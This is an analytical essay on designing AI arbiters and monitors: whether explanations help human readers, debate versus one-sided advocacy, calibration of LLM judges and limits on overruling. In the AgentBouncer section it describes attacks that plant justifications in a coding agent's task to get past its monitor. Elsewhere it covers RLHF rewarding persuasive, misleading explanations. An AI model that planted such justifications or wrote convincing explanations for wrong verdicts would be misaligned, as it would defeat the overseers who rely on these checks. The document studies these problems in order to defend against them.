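In the used-car experiment, explanations raised readers' acceptance of right verdicts by 4.7 points (g) and of wrong verdicts by 2.3 points (d), if we take the small drop in rejections of wrong verdicts at face value. If an arbiter gets 900 of 1,000 verdicts right, explanations would lead readers to accept about 42 more of the right verdicts and about 2 more of the wrong ones. The explanations therefore help only if the harm from accepting a wrong verdict is less than about 18 times the benefit of accepting a right one.

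| Share of verdicts that are right | Explanations help if a wrong acceptance costs less than |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6 times the gain from a right one |
| 90% | 18 times |
| 98% | 100 times |
| 99.8% | 1,020 times |

These limits are rough because the experiment measured d imprecisely. Its results are compatible with a drop in corrections of about 8 points, which would lower the limit for the 90 percent arbiter from 18 to about 5. They are also compatible with a small rise, in which case explanations would help without any such limit. For the separate assessments, where the drop was significant, the limit at 90 percent is about 7.

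The calculation should cover each type of verdict separately, because mistakes have different consequences. In the earlier example with 1,000 sensor disagreements, the arbiter returns "trust the camera" 933 times and is wrong in 2 of those cases. Accepting this verdict avoids an unnecessary stop when it is right and means hitting an obstacle when it is wrong. If explanations had the same effects as in the used-car experiment, they would help as long as a hit did less than about 950 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. Accepting the verdict "brake" avoids a hit when it is right and causes an unnecessary stop when it is wrong, so explanations would help unless a hit did hardly more harm than a stop.

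A team needs its own values of g and d, because a driver with one second to react is in a very different position from a car buyer with at least 20 seconds for every listing. Someone who has read hundreds of correct verdicts in a row may pay less attention to the next one. If so, d would be larger in use than in a short experiment.

### Many readers barely look at the explanation

Spillner and colleagues originally planned to study how the presentation of an explanation affects trust. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They first made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion, with or without an explanation, and made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

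When the AI disagreed with their first choice, the 283 participants in the analysis switched to its answer in 48 percent of cases if it was right, and gave up a correct answer for it in 34 percent if it was wrong. This suggests they could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 percent, about the same as the AI's own 73 percent. These figures combine people who saw explanations with people who saw none, so they do not measure the effect of the explanations.

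The breakdown by type of explanation is more worrying. Participants with no prior experience of AI who read text explanations switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3 percent of cases) as when it was right (76.7 percent). For those with experience, the rates were 36.9 percent when it was wrong and 51.1 percent when it was right. These are exploratory comparisons of small subgroups. The condition without explanations and the one with text also came from different rounds of the study, which used different AI systems, so the change of system may account for some of the difference between them.

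Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the option that was clearly wrong. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent did not follow the instruction. Some may have read it and ignored it, but many probably never saw it, because participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8 percent of all cases. Whenever the hidden instruction appeared, the AI agreed with the participant's first choice, and across the study people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them.

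An explanation can do little to correct an error the reader already shares. If the safety driver also believes the lane is open, they may not read a remark in the explanation that the lidar has reported an object for ten scans. A warning that the reader must not miss should be part of the verdict or trigger a separate alarm.

### Give readers the evidence

Warren and colleagues tested what happens when readers can check the AI for themselves. Their 208 participants each judged eight claims that an AI had labelled true or false, half of them wrongly. For each claim, participants could either use the AI's prediction or ask for more research. One group got explanations of the verdict, another got explanations of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third got a restatement of the verdict and certainty. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind the AI's answer in the same window.

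| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | Restatement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used it when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |

People gave the explanations better ratings, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's prediction. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when the evidence is easy to reach. That is plausible, but the experiment had no condition without evidence, so it can't show that the evidence made the difference. A team should also consider how much of the evidence people left unopened, because those who got an explanation were less likely to look at all the material that could have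 exposed an error in it.

Evidence is most useful when the reader can judge its quality. Some participants used the explanation and the evidence together, and became suspicious when the two did not match. Others relied on superficial signs and found a document more credible because it contained statistics, although they did not know the document's source.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) would go further and have domain experts verify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of relying on explanations produced afterwards. These checks can show how often an arbiter is right, but someone approving a particular action still needs help judging that case. A reviewer of software agents can examine the proposed command, the files it would change and the output of a test if these appear next to the verdict. The driver in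 the car has no time to examine evidence like this, but a display could mark where the lidar reports an object so that the driver knows where to look.

### An older debate about overreliance

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that these gains had appeared only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. Under those conditions, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often raises their score. Their study used an AI about as accurate as the participants, on three datasets. People did better with the AI's help than without it, but explanations added no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

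Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, could still raise trust. A team can test for this by giving a third group of readers filler text of the same length, much like Warren and colleagues' restatement. If the filler raises acceptance as much as the real explanation does, the increase doesn't come from the explanation's content.

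Language models can generate a detailed argument for almost any answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with search engines as aids for 80 people checking factual claims. People relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues warn against replacing the source passages with model explanations when the stakes are high.

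Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a more hopeful account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when:

r × L > c

Here r is the reader's estimate of the chance that the verdict is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong verdict, and c is the effort of checking. Their experiments varied the effort of checking and the benefit of being right. When the task was hard to do without help, explanations reduced overreliance compared with showing the prediction alone. Explanations that were harder to understand increased overreliance, and a bonus for good performance reduced it.

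This also suggests why the findings conflict. An explanation that points to something easy to check lowers c, so more people check. A fluent explanation that gives them nothing to check may only lower r, so fewer people check. A driver told that "the lidar has reported an object 30 metres ahead for ten scans" knows where to look, while one told that "the image shows an open lane" is expected to take the arbiter's word for it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites further evidence that the type of explanation matters. In one experiment, causal explanations helped people recognize when the AI was wrong, but misleading text combined with misleading visual cues could doubly deceive them.

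Schemmer and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that explanations had no additional effect. A later meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Mishra and colleagues also cite, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. These are average results, so a particular explanation design could still help, but its developer should have to show that it does.

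Recent work with language models has mostly repeated the older findings. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three of the four groups also read an explanation, which was neutral for one group, mildly persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. None of the styles significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, and much of the extra reliance with explanations was on wrong predictions.

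The extremely persuasive text did not increase reliance further, perhaps because readers noticed the exaggeration, but it slowed them down. In the two persuasive groups, 22.5 and 23.8 percent of participants were more accurate than the AI, compared with 30.0 percent of those who saw the prediction alone and 31.2 percent of those who saw neutral explanations. That difference was not significant. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one could probably write persuasive text that sounds less like an advertisement.

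### When explanations corrected a driver's beliefs

The best case for explanations comes from a real self-driving car. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the last stage of a neural network that plans the car's path. The new version first assigned probabilities to familiar situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", then used only those probabilities to score each possible path. The dashboard showed them as percentages. Because the scores depended only on these probabilities, the display included the basis for the planner's choice, which text written afterwards can leave out.

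On a closed course, the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The display showed a stopped vehicle, although there was none. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place again, which supported the display's explanation.

In another test, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the display showed a probability of under 1 percent for "close to cyclist". The driver noticed and became more cautious, switching on the self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the planner had ignored the cyclist and chosen paths that would have led to a collision, and that a separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

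The team then showed reconstructions of three such events to 120 people online. Participants agreed less with the driver's mistaken first belief when they saw the real explanation (an average rating of 3.37) than when they saw a generic one (5.46). This is good evidence that an explanation can correct a false belief about how a car works, but the test did not measure whether people would brake at the right moment. The display also supported the correct belief in all three events, so we can't tell from this experiment how people react when the display misleads them. Misleading displays could be common, since on test data only 23 percent of the situations the network reported were really present.

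The cyclist test is still a useful model for an arbiter. The driver used the display to predict where the system might fail and adjusted their behavior before the next run, when they had time to think and didn't have to decide within a second whether to believe the display.

### When the explanation argues for only one side

A language model that writes its explanation after its verdict is like an advocate with an assigned side. Researchers have studied this situation as "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters and a judge decides whether to accept it. The assigned answer is right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work with language models in which stronger consultants won more agreement and made judges less accurate. A judge who always believes the consultant is right only 50 percent of the time, so accuracy was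 almost bound to fall as agreement rose.

The usual alternative is debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and respond to each other. Two experiments with human judges compared these formats. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser.

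| Experiment | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known topics (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known topics (Carro and colleagues) | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

On the COVID-19 claims, a single adviser lowered accuracy most among people who had started with mainstream scientific views, from 63.4 to 55.9 percent. Debate raised accuracy in a similar group from 64.2 to 71.1 percent. So people can abandon correct beliefs after hearing a one-sided argument.

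The newer result supports the same conclusion but is weaker than it looks. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debate group's gain was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but part of it may have come from the group's unusually low start. The group began well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the group with one adviser. With only about 90 people, its final score of 57.6 percent is also not clearly better than guessing.

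A group's accuracy also depends on how it combines its members' decisions. When Carro and colleagues treated individual judgements after the debate as votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Group discussion after the debate brought no further gain. A team that reviews an arbiter's disputed verdicts could therefore have its members decide separately before they talk.

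Language models benefited much less than people from reading both sides. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after a debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. All of these models are well behind current ones. Even so, a developer who uses a second model to read the arbiter's explanation can't assume that the model will catch the errors, and should test it as they would a human reader.

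A second one-sided argument may not help a judge. In a preliminary experiment on programming problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gave LLM judges arguments from two consultants, each defending its own answer without seeing the other's. The larger judge did no better than with a single consultant, and the smaller judge did significantly worse. But in a debate, an opponent can point out the specific flaw in an argument.

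An arbiter gives better advice than a consultant who is wrong half the time, so its one-sided explanations should do less harm. But when the arbiter is wrong, the reader is in the same position as someone whose consultant argues for the wrong answer. If there are a few minutes to decide, the developer could give a second model the same evidence and have it argue against the verdict. The debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment ran to as many as 600 words, which is manageable for an engineer reviewing a log but too long to help a driver.

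### Training on approval can make wrong verdicts more convincing

Training can select for persuasive explanations even if nobody intends it to. Developers often tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If raters can't tell whether a verdict is right, they can reward only how good its explanation looks.

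Choosing explanations because they convince readers can make those readers miss more errors. Suppose a model drafts four explanations for every verdict, and each draft has a 50 percent chance of convincing a reader if the verdict is right and a 30 percent chance if it is wrong. If the drafts succeed or fail independently and the team always picks a convincing one when there is one, readers will accept 94 percent of right verdicts and 76 percent of wrong ones. The verdicts are no more accurate than before, but readers now correct 24 percent of the errors instead of 70 percent. Training that rewards convincing text also tends to make readers accept more wrong verdicts.

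Real preference data have such biases. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs, and that optimizing for these preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers, whether or not they are correct. An arbiter tuned on such ratings could learn to write "the lane is clear" when it should write "the lane is probably clear."

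*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how RLHF changed a model's language. The share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. On a test in which an assistant describes products, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Satisfaction and misleading language can therefore rise together. A team would have to measure how many more wrong decisions its own readers accept, because these results don't cover that.

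Training with debate might weaken this incentive, because an opponent can expose a misleading argument. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kenton and colleagues in which models trained with debate exploited flaws in their reward less than models given standard training on AI feedback. They also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters still learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

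If a team compares several prompts or models for writing explanations and keeps the version that reviewers like best, it may be choosing the one that hides errors most effectively. To avoid this, the team can compare the versions on verdicts known to be right or wrong, choose the one that leads to the least harm by the formula above, and then test it on new readers and new cases. The comparison should include the verdict with no explanation.

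## Limit what the arbiter sees and when it may overrule

An arbiter's error rates depend partly on the evidence in its input, and the harm from its errors depends on which decisions it can overrule. The developer controls both the input and the power to overrule, and changing them is often cheaper than buying a better model.

### Choose the evidence before the model

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, measured how much the form of the evidence matters. They studied Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's open driving model, which writes a short reason for its next manoeuvre and then plans a path for the following 6.4 seconds. Their monitors raise an alarm when the path doesn't carry out the stated manoeuvre.

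In one case, the model's stated plan was to nudge left around a trash bin on a road that bent to the right. The planned path did this, moving the car from 0.96 metres right of the lane centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Because of the bend, however, the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a contradiction when it received the path only as a list of positions relative to that heading. When the prompt also contained the lane offsets, Opus accepted the path.

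Two people labelled the cases, and 26 of the 100 paths in the main test did not match the stated manoeuvre. The table shows how three judges did with each form of evidence.

| Evidence | Judge | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only | Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 22 | 28 | 0.58 |
| Positions only | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Positions only | Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 21 | 28 | 0.56 |
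| With lane offsets | Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 23 | 16 | 0.71 |
| With lane offsets | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| With lane offsets | Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

F1 combines two shares. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real mismatches that the monitor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Opus with lane offsets, precision is 21/25 (0.84) and recall is 21/26 (0.81). F1, which is high only when both are high, is 0.82.

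With the better evidence, the small Qwen model beat Opus working from positions alone, 0.71 to 0.61. Qwen's lead comes from finding five more mismatches, so another sample could shrink it. The benefit of lane offsets is more certain, because all four judges in the study improved, mostly by raising fewer false alarms. Some of the gain may come from the prompt, since Yu and colleagues also adapted the scoring instructions and examples to the new evidence.

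However, F1 is a poor basis for choosing a monitor. It gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so it ranks Opus above Qwen when both have the lane offsets. Qwen missed 3 mismatches to Opus's 5 but raised 12 more false alarms. By the expected-cost formula, Qwen is the better choice in this sample if a miss is more than 6 times as bad as a false alarm. F1 also depends on the base rate. If 2 percent of paths were mismatched instead of 26 percent, the same Opus monitor would have an F1 of about 0.36.

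Speed also limits the choice. Qwen reasoned for about 30 seconds per verdict, far too long for a car that plans a new path every tenth of a second. Jev took 0.1 seconds with lane offsets, but its F1 was lower.

Monitoring software agents depends on evidence in the same way. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) presents an arbiter that checks a coding agent's system calls, the requests through which programs ask the operating system to open files, start processes or use the network. In one of the paper's attacks, a tool validates software patches as advertised but also deletes a system file. A monitor that reads only the agent's tool calls can't detect the deletion. One such monitor let every attack of this type through, while AgentBouncer, which intercepts the deletion itself, let through 7 percent.

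In attacks that used the network, AgentBouncer's arbiter could read the full address and content of web requests, while a competing monitor running on the same language model could not. The competing monitor judged the connection to the attacker safe in 32 of 100 attacks, and AgentBouncer did so in 2. When a program tried to write to a file, AgentBouncer's arbiter could see which file but not what the program would write, and 5 of 20 attempts to plant malicious code in a shell start-up file succeeded.

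A developer can find such gaps by listing what each verdict depends on and checking that the input contains it. The car arbiter's input needs to include whether the object is in the car's own lane, because on a bend this can't be determined from distance alone. It also needs to include how many scans the object appeared in and whether the lidar has recently given false readings. It should leave out names, certificates and other details irrelevant to the verdict.

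### Decide whether to show it a subsystem's own reasons

A subsystem built on a language model can supply its own explanation, and the developer has to decide whether the arbiter should read it.

Joos and Pradel let their arbiter see the agent's explanation of a tool call, along with the user's task, the call itself and the requested access. The arbiter judges whether the access is safe and whether the task needs it. A system call alone often doesn't reveal its purpose, and an arbiter that doesn't know the purpose may block legitimate work. In tests on 340 attacks, their system, AgentBouncer, cut the share that succeeded from 99.41 to 10.59 percent, and the agent completed about as many normal tasks as before.

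The objection is that the explanation comes from the component under suspicion. If an attacker has misled the agent, the agent's reasons will probably repeat the attacker's story. Joos and Pradel withhold tool outputs from the arbiter, but they acknowledge that planted instructions can influence the task description, the tool call and the agent's reasons, all of which it reads. Attacks that planted a justification in the task succeeded in 14.12 percent of cases, compared with 7.06 percent for attacks without one. Most of the extra successes were steps that did no obvious harm by themselves, such as reading a sensitive file. When the harm was visible in the system call, the justification usually failed. For example, the arbiter blocked a supposed "mandatory pre-check" that would have overwritten the user's cloud credentials.

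These results can't show whether including the agent's reasons was a good choice. In those attacks, the justification also reached the arbiter through the task description, and neither of the two ablations (tests that remove or replace a component) removed only the agent's reasons. Claude Code's auto mode instead withholds the agent's explanations from its reviewer.

Honest subsystems can mislead an arbiter too. Yu and colleagues found that 50 of Alpamayo's 150 stated reasons were unreliable, and 43 of those misdescribed the scene or made a claim the images did not support. One stated reason was to keep distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. A monitor that accepts such a reason will approve a path that carries it out. The F1 scores above exclude these 50 cases, which people had removed by hand. Unsafe paths were more common among the removed cases (8 of 50)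 than among those that remained (9 of 100). Of the 9 unsafe paths that remained, 2 matched their stated reasons, so even a perfect consistency check would have passed them.

The arbiter can still use the stated reason as a claim to test. Yu and colleagues ask the judge only to check whether the path nudges left, not to believe that doing so is wise. Similarly, when an agent writes that it needs network access to install a package, the arbiter can check whether the address belongs to the package registry. Evidence locking can help if the arbiter writes its notes on the raw evidence before it receives the subsystem's reasons.

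To choose between the designs, the tester can run the same recorded cases with and without the subsystem's reasons and compare misses and false alarms. The set should include cases where the subsystem is wrong but gives a plausible reason. An arbiter that can spot a bad reason may still follow it, just as Kawada and Kellis's models followed wrong answers they could spot.

### A rule under which only one side can win

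The next decision is when the arbiter's verdict should prevail. Yue Wu's fault-diagnosis system has an explicit rule for this. Its statistical engine returns a diagnosis with a confidence between 0 and 1. The language model then receives the vibration measurements, a set of charts and the engine's answer, and returns its own diagnosis and confidence. The rule uses a minimum confidence θ and a margin Δ:

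- If the two diagnoses agree and the higher confidence is at least θ, the system reports that diagnosis.
- If they disagree, the system reports the model's diagnosis, provided the model's confidence is at least θ and exceeds the engine's by at least Δ.
- In all other cases, the system abstains and asks for a manual review or more data.

Under this rule, the system never adopts the engine's verdict when the engine and the model disagree. If the engine is 99 percent confident and the model is 40 percent confident, the system abstains. The engine can only block the model's verdict, which it does when its own confidence is high enough.

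That may be reasonable when the engine is weak. In Wu's simulated data, the engine alone was right 67.1 percent of the time and the full system 95.7 percent. In one example, the engine diagnosed a gear fault with 46.6 percent confidence, and the model correctly overruled it, diagnosing looseness with 85 percent confidence. But a factory with a better engine would need a different rule, and Wu gives no values for θ or Δ to start from.

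The rule also depends on the two confidence figures being comparable. Wu measures the model's confidence by asking it several times and taking the share of answers that agree, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores close to 1.

Take an invented set of 100 conflicts in which the engine reports bearing damage with a confidence of 0.75 and the model reports a healthy machine with a confidence of 0.96, because 24 of its 25 answers agreed. Later inspection shows that the engine was right in 75 cases, the model in 15 and neither in 10. With θ at 0.7 and Δ at 0.2, the results are:

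| Rule | Engine's confidence | Model's confidence | Outcome | Result in 100 conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's rule, confidence as reported | 0.75 | 0.96 | Model wins | 15 right, 85 wrong |
| Wu's rule, model's confidence corrected | 0.75 | 0.15 | System abstains | 100 manual reviews |
| Same rule for both sides, corrected | 0.75 | 0.15 | Engine wins | 75 right, 25 wrong |

The system uses the overconfident model's diagnosis in every conflict, although the model is right in only 15 of them. Correcting the model's confidence prevents the wrong diagnoses but sends every case to a person. To use the better diagnosis automatically, the system needs a rule that can also select the engine's diagnosis.

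The corrected figure has to be calculated from cases where the model and the engine disagree. The model might be right in 96 percent of all cases, most of them easy ones on which the engine agrees, and still be right in only 15 percent of the disagreements. When two diagnoses conflict, at most one is correct, so confidences of 0.75 and 0.96 can't both be accurate for the same set of conflicts.

The correction can change which diagnosis wins only if it is applied before the conflict is resolved. Wu states the rule in terms of corrected confidences, but in the overall description of the system, the correction is applied to the winning diagnosis afterward. The reported accuracy is the same with and without the correction, which fits the later timing. At that stage, the correction only gives the operator a more realistic confidence figure.

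### Check what a confidence figure means

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that prove right. If an arbiter is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 verdicts that it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts verdicts into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

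Suppose an arbiter reports a confidence of 0.9 on half its verdicts and gets 70 percent of those right, and reports 0.6 on the other half and gets 60 percent right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10. A low ECE doesn't make an arbiter useful. One that is right 70 percent of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but people can't use its confidence to choose which verdicts to check.

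LLM judges tend to be overconfident, and even strong ones can be badly overconfident on unfamiliar tasks. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked three judges to decide, without reference material, whether answers to general questions contained made-up content. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels in 56 percent of cases, barely better than chance, but its average confidence was 96 percent.

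On more familiar tasks, high-confidence verdicts were usually correct. When GPT-6 Astra chose the better of two answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, it was wrong in only 2.0 to 3.5 percent of cases. But these confident errors made up 25 to 41 percent of all its errors on the two test sets, and a rule that checks only doubtful verdicts would miss them.

One way to get a better confidence figure is to estimate it from inside the judge's network. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers in one layer of the network to estimate the chance that the judge's verdict is right. On test sets that the probe had not trained on, it cut Llama 70B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.145 to 0.077 on the harder set, JudgeBench, but raised it from 0.045 to 0.067 on the easier one, RewardBench. The probe's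 estimates were cautious, while a judge's high stated confidence is nearly correct on easy cases. The method also needs access to the judge's internal numbers, which commercial services often don't provide.

Another option is to leave the judge unchanged and correct its stated confidence with a formula fitted to labelled cases. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant T. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). Platt scaling also adds a constant, which can shift all the confidence scores up or down.

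*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether a correction fitted to one task works on another. The study used eight small judges and eight tasks, including arithmetic, programming and summarization, which gave 448 combinations. A correction counted as harmful if it increased the average squared difference between the judge's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

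| Correction | Share of combinations in which it did harm |
|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another task | 13% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task | 9% |

Using sixteen labelled cases from the task itself therefore worked better than reusing a Platt correction from another task. It was only slightly better than reusing a temperature from another task, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. With four somewhat stronger judges, reused Platt corrections did harm 55 percent of the time, perhaps because there was less to correct. Afrin and Shihab included only one frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its results were in the same direction.

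Li and colleagues saw a similar problem with Jev, even though they fitted a separate temperature for each task. On new cases, the correction improved Jev's confidence on factuality checks but made it worse on both sets of paired answers. The fitted temperatures ranged from 0.65, which raises high confidences, to 4.45, which lowers them sharply.

Neither kind of scaling normally changes how verdicts rank by confidence, so a team that reviews the least certain 20 percent of an arbiter's verdicts will review the same cases before and after the correction. Correction matters when a rule compares two confidences, as Wu's does, or uses a fixed cutoff, but it can also make decisions worse. In one test, Afrin and Shihab accepted every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.5. Borrowed Platt corrections pushed many confidences below that cutoff, so the share of accepted verdicts fell from 74 to 37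 percent and the average cost of the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728. A team that changes the correction has to set the cutoff again.

### Set the abstention threshold

The right cutoff depends on what abstaining costs. Let c be the calibrated confidence, L the cost of acting on a wrong verdict and A the cost of abstaining, such as a manual review or an unnecessary slowdown. If acting on a right verdict costs nothing, acting is cheaper on average when (1 − c) × L is less than A, or:

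c > 1 − A / L

If a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as bad as a review, the system should act only when its confidence is above 95 percent. The cutoff should differ between verdicts. Trusting the camera by mistake might be 1,000 times as bad as slowing down, so that verdict would need confidence above 99.9 percent. No test with a few hundred cases can show that an arbiter's confidence is accurate to that level. If a mistake is that bad, the car should in practice slow down nearly every time.

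A developer can also use risk control, which chooses the threshold from labelled cases without trusting the confidence figures. The developer sets a limit on the miss rate, for example 5 percent, and picks a threshold at which a statistical upper bound on the miss rate stays below that limit. If the arbiter catches all of 59 representative dangerous cases at a threshold fixed in advance, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of such cases. Trying many thresholds on the same cases and keeping one that passes would undermine this guarantee, so risk-control methods correct for it.

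Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used risk control to set the alarm threshold of a simple monitor that scores a language model's output as it appears. On mathematical reasoning and on deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe answers, the monitor performed about as well as more elaborate statistical monitors. Risk control's guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the labelled cases used to set the threshold.

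Li and colleagues let Jev decide when its confidence was above a threshold and passed the other cases to GPT-6 Astra. When they chose the threshold that looked best on about 100 labelled cases, they had about a 45 percent risk of losing more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. Choosing it more cautiously, by a lower confidence bound on accuracy, cut that risk to about 5 percent.

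### Compare four limits on the power to overrule

Confidence thresholds help only with errors that the arbiter marks as doubtful. A developer can also restrict what the arbiter may do, regardless of how confident it is.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain when unsure | Errors made with low confidence | Reviews and delays, while confident errors still get through |
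| Overrule only on evidence the arbiter can test | Overruling a subsystem on a guess | Some subsystem errors stay in place, and testing takes time |
| Overrule only towards the safer action | Dangers that the arbiter itself would let through | Unnecessary stops, and no relief from an overcautious default |
| Leave the final check to fixed rules | Any action the rules forbid | Blocked work, and no protection from dangers nobody foresaw |

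**An arbiter should abstain when it is unsure.** How often it has to abstain depends on how hard the cases are. In Li and colleagues' main test, Jev abstained on 31 percent of the cases, and the combined system was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41 percent of its price. On two harder sets, Jev had to abstain on 74 percent to match GPT-6. Its confidence was also less reliable when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Of the verdicts Jev gave with at least 0.9 confidence, 7.9 percent were wrong on such pairs, against 1.5 percent when the right answer was the more elaborate one. Abstaining also requires someone or something to take over. With a second to decide, the car can't ask a person, so abstaining means choosing a default action such as braking.

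**The arbiter should overrule only on evidence it can test.** *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit in a help service for a supercomputing centre. The service uses 28 fixed rules to identify why the centre's chatbot gave a poor answer, such as a gap in the documentation or a search that missed the right page. A language model then checks the result and can search the documentation itself. It may overturn only seven types of decision, all based on evidence it can check this way. Its other objections go to human reviewers.

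| Who decides | Agreement with experts, development cases (99) | Agreement with experts, held-out cases (45) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules alone | 73% | 64% |
| Model alone | 80% | 71% |
| Model, if its confidence is at least 0.8 | 77% | 67% |
| Model, only on evidence it can test | 81% | 71% |

Letting the model overrule on testable evidence did better than letting it overrule when confident, but the held-out results differ by only two cases. Giving the model full control worked equally well there, and it wrongly reported a gap in the documentation less often (once, against five times). Jiang and colleagues therefore don't claim that the limit improves accuracy. They chose it because people can inspect the seven conditions, and because the fixed rules limit the damage if the model gets worse. Help-desk errors also do little harm, so these results aren't evidence about emergency braking.

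In the car, the limit would stop the arbiter from dismissing a lidar reading as "probably spray" before testing that explanation, perhaps by checking whether the object stays in place over the next three scans. At ten scans per second, this takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres. If the test can't finish in time, the car has to brake.

**A developer can let the arbiter overrule only towards the safer action.** How much this limit achieves depends on what the car does by default. In the earlier example of 1,000 disagreements, 20 involve real obstacles, and the arbiter misses 2 of them and raises 49 false alarms. If the car normally follows the camera, an arbiter that may only add braking reduces the collisions from 20 to 2 but causes 49 unnecessary stops. It can't make the car hit an obstacle it would otherwise have avoided. If the car normally brakes at every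 disagreement, an arbiter with this limit can't change the outcome, and all 980 unnecessary stops remain. To avoid most of them, the developer has to let the arbiter release the brakes, and then its 2 misses become collisions that the default would have prevented.

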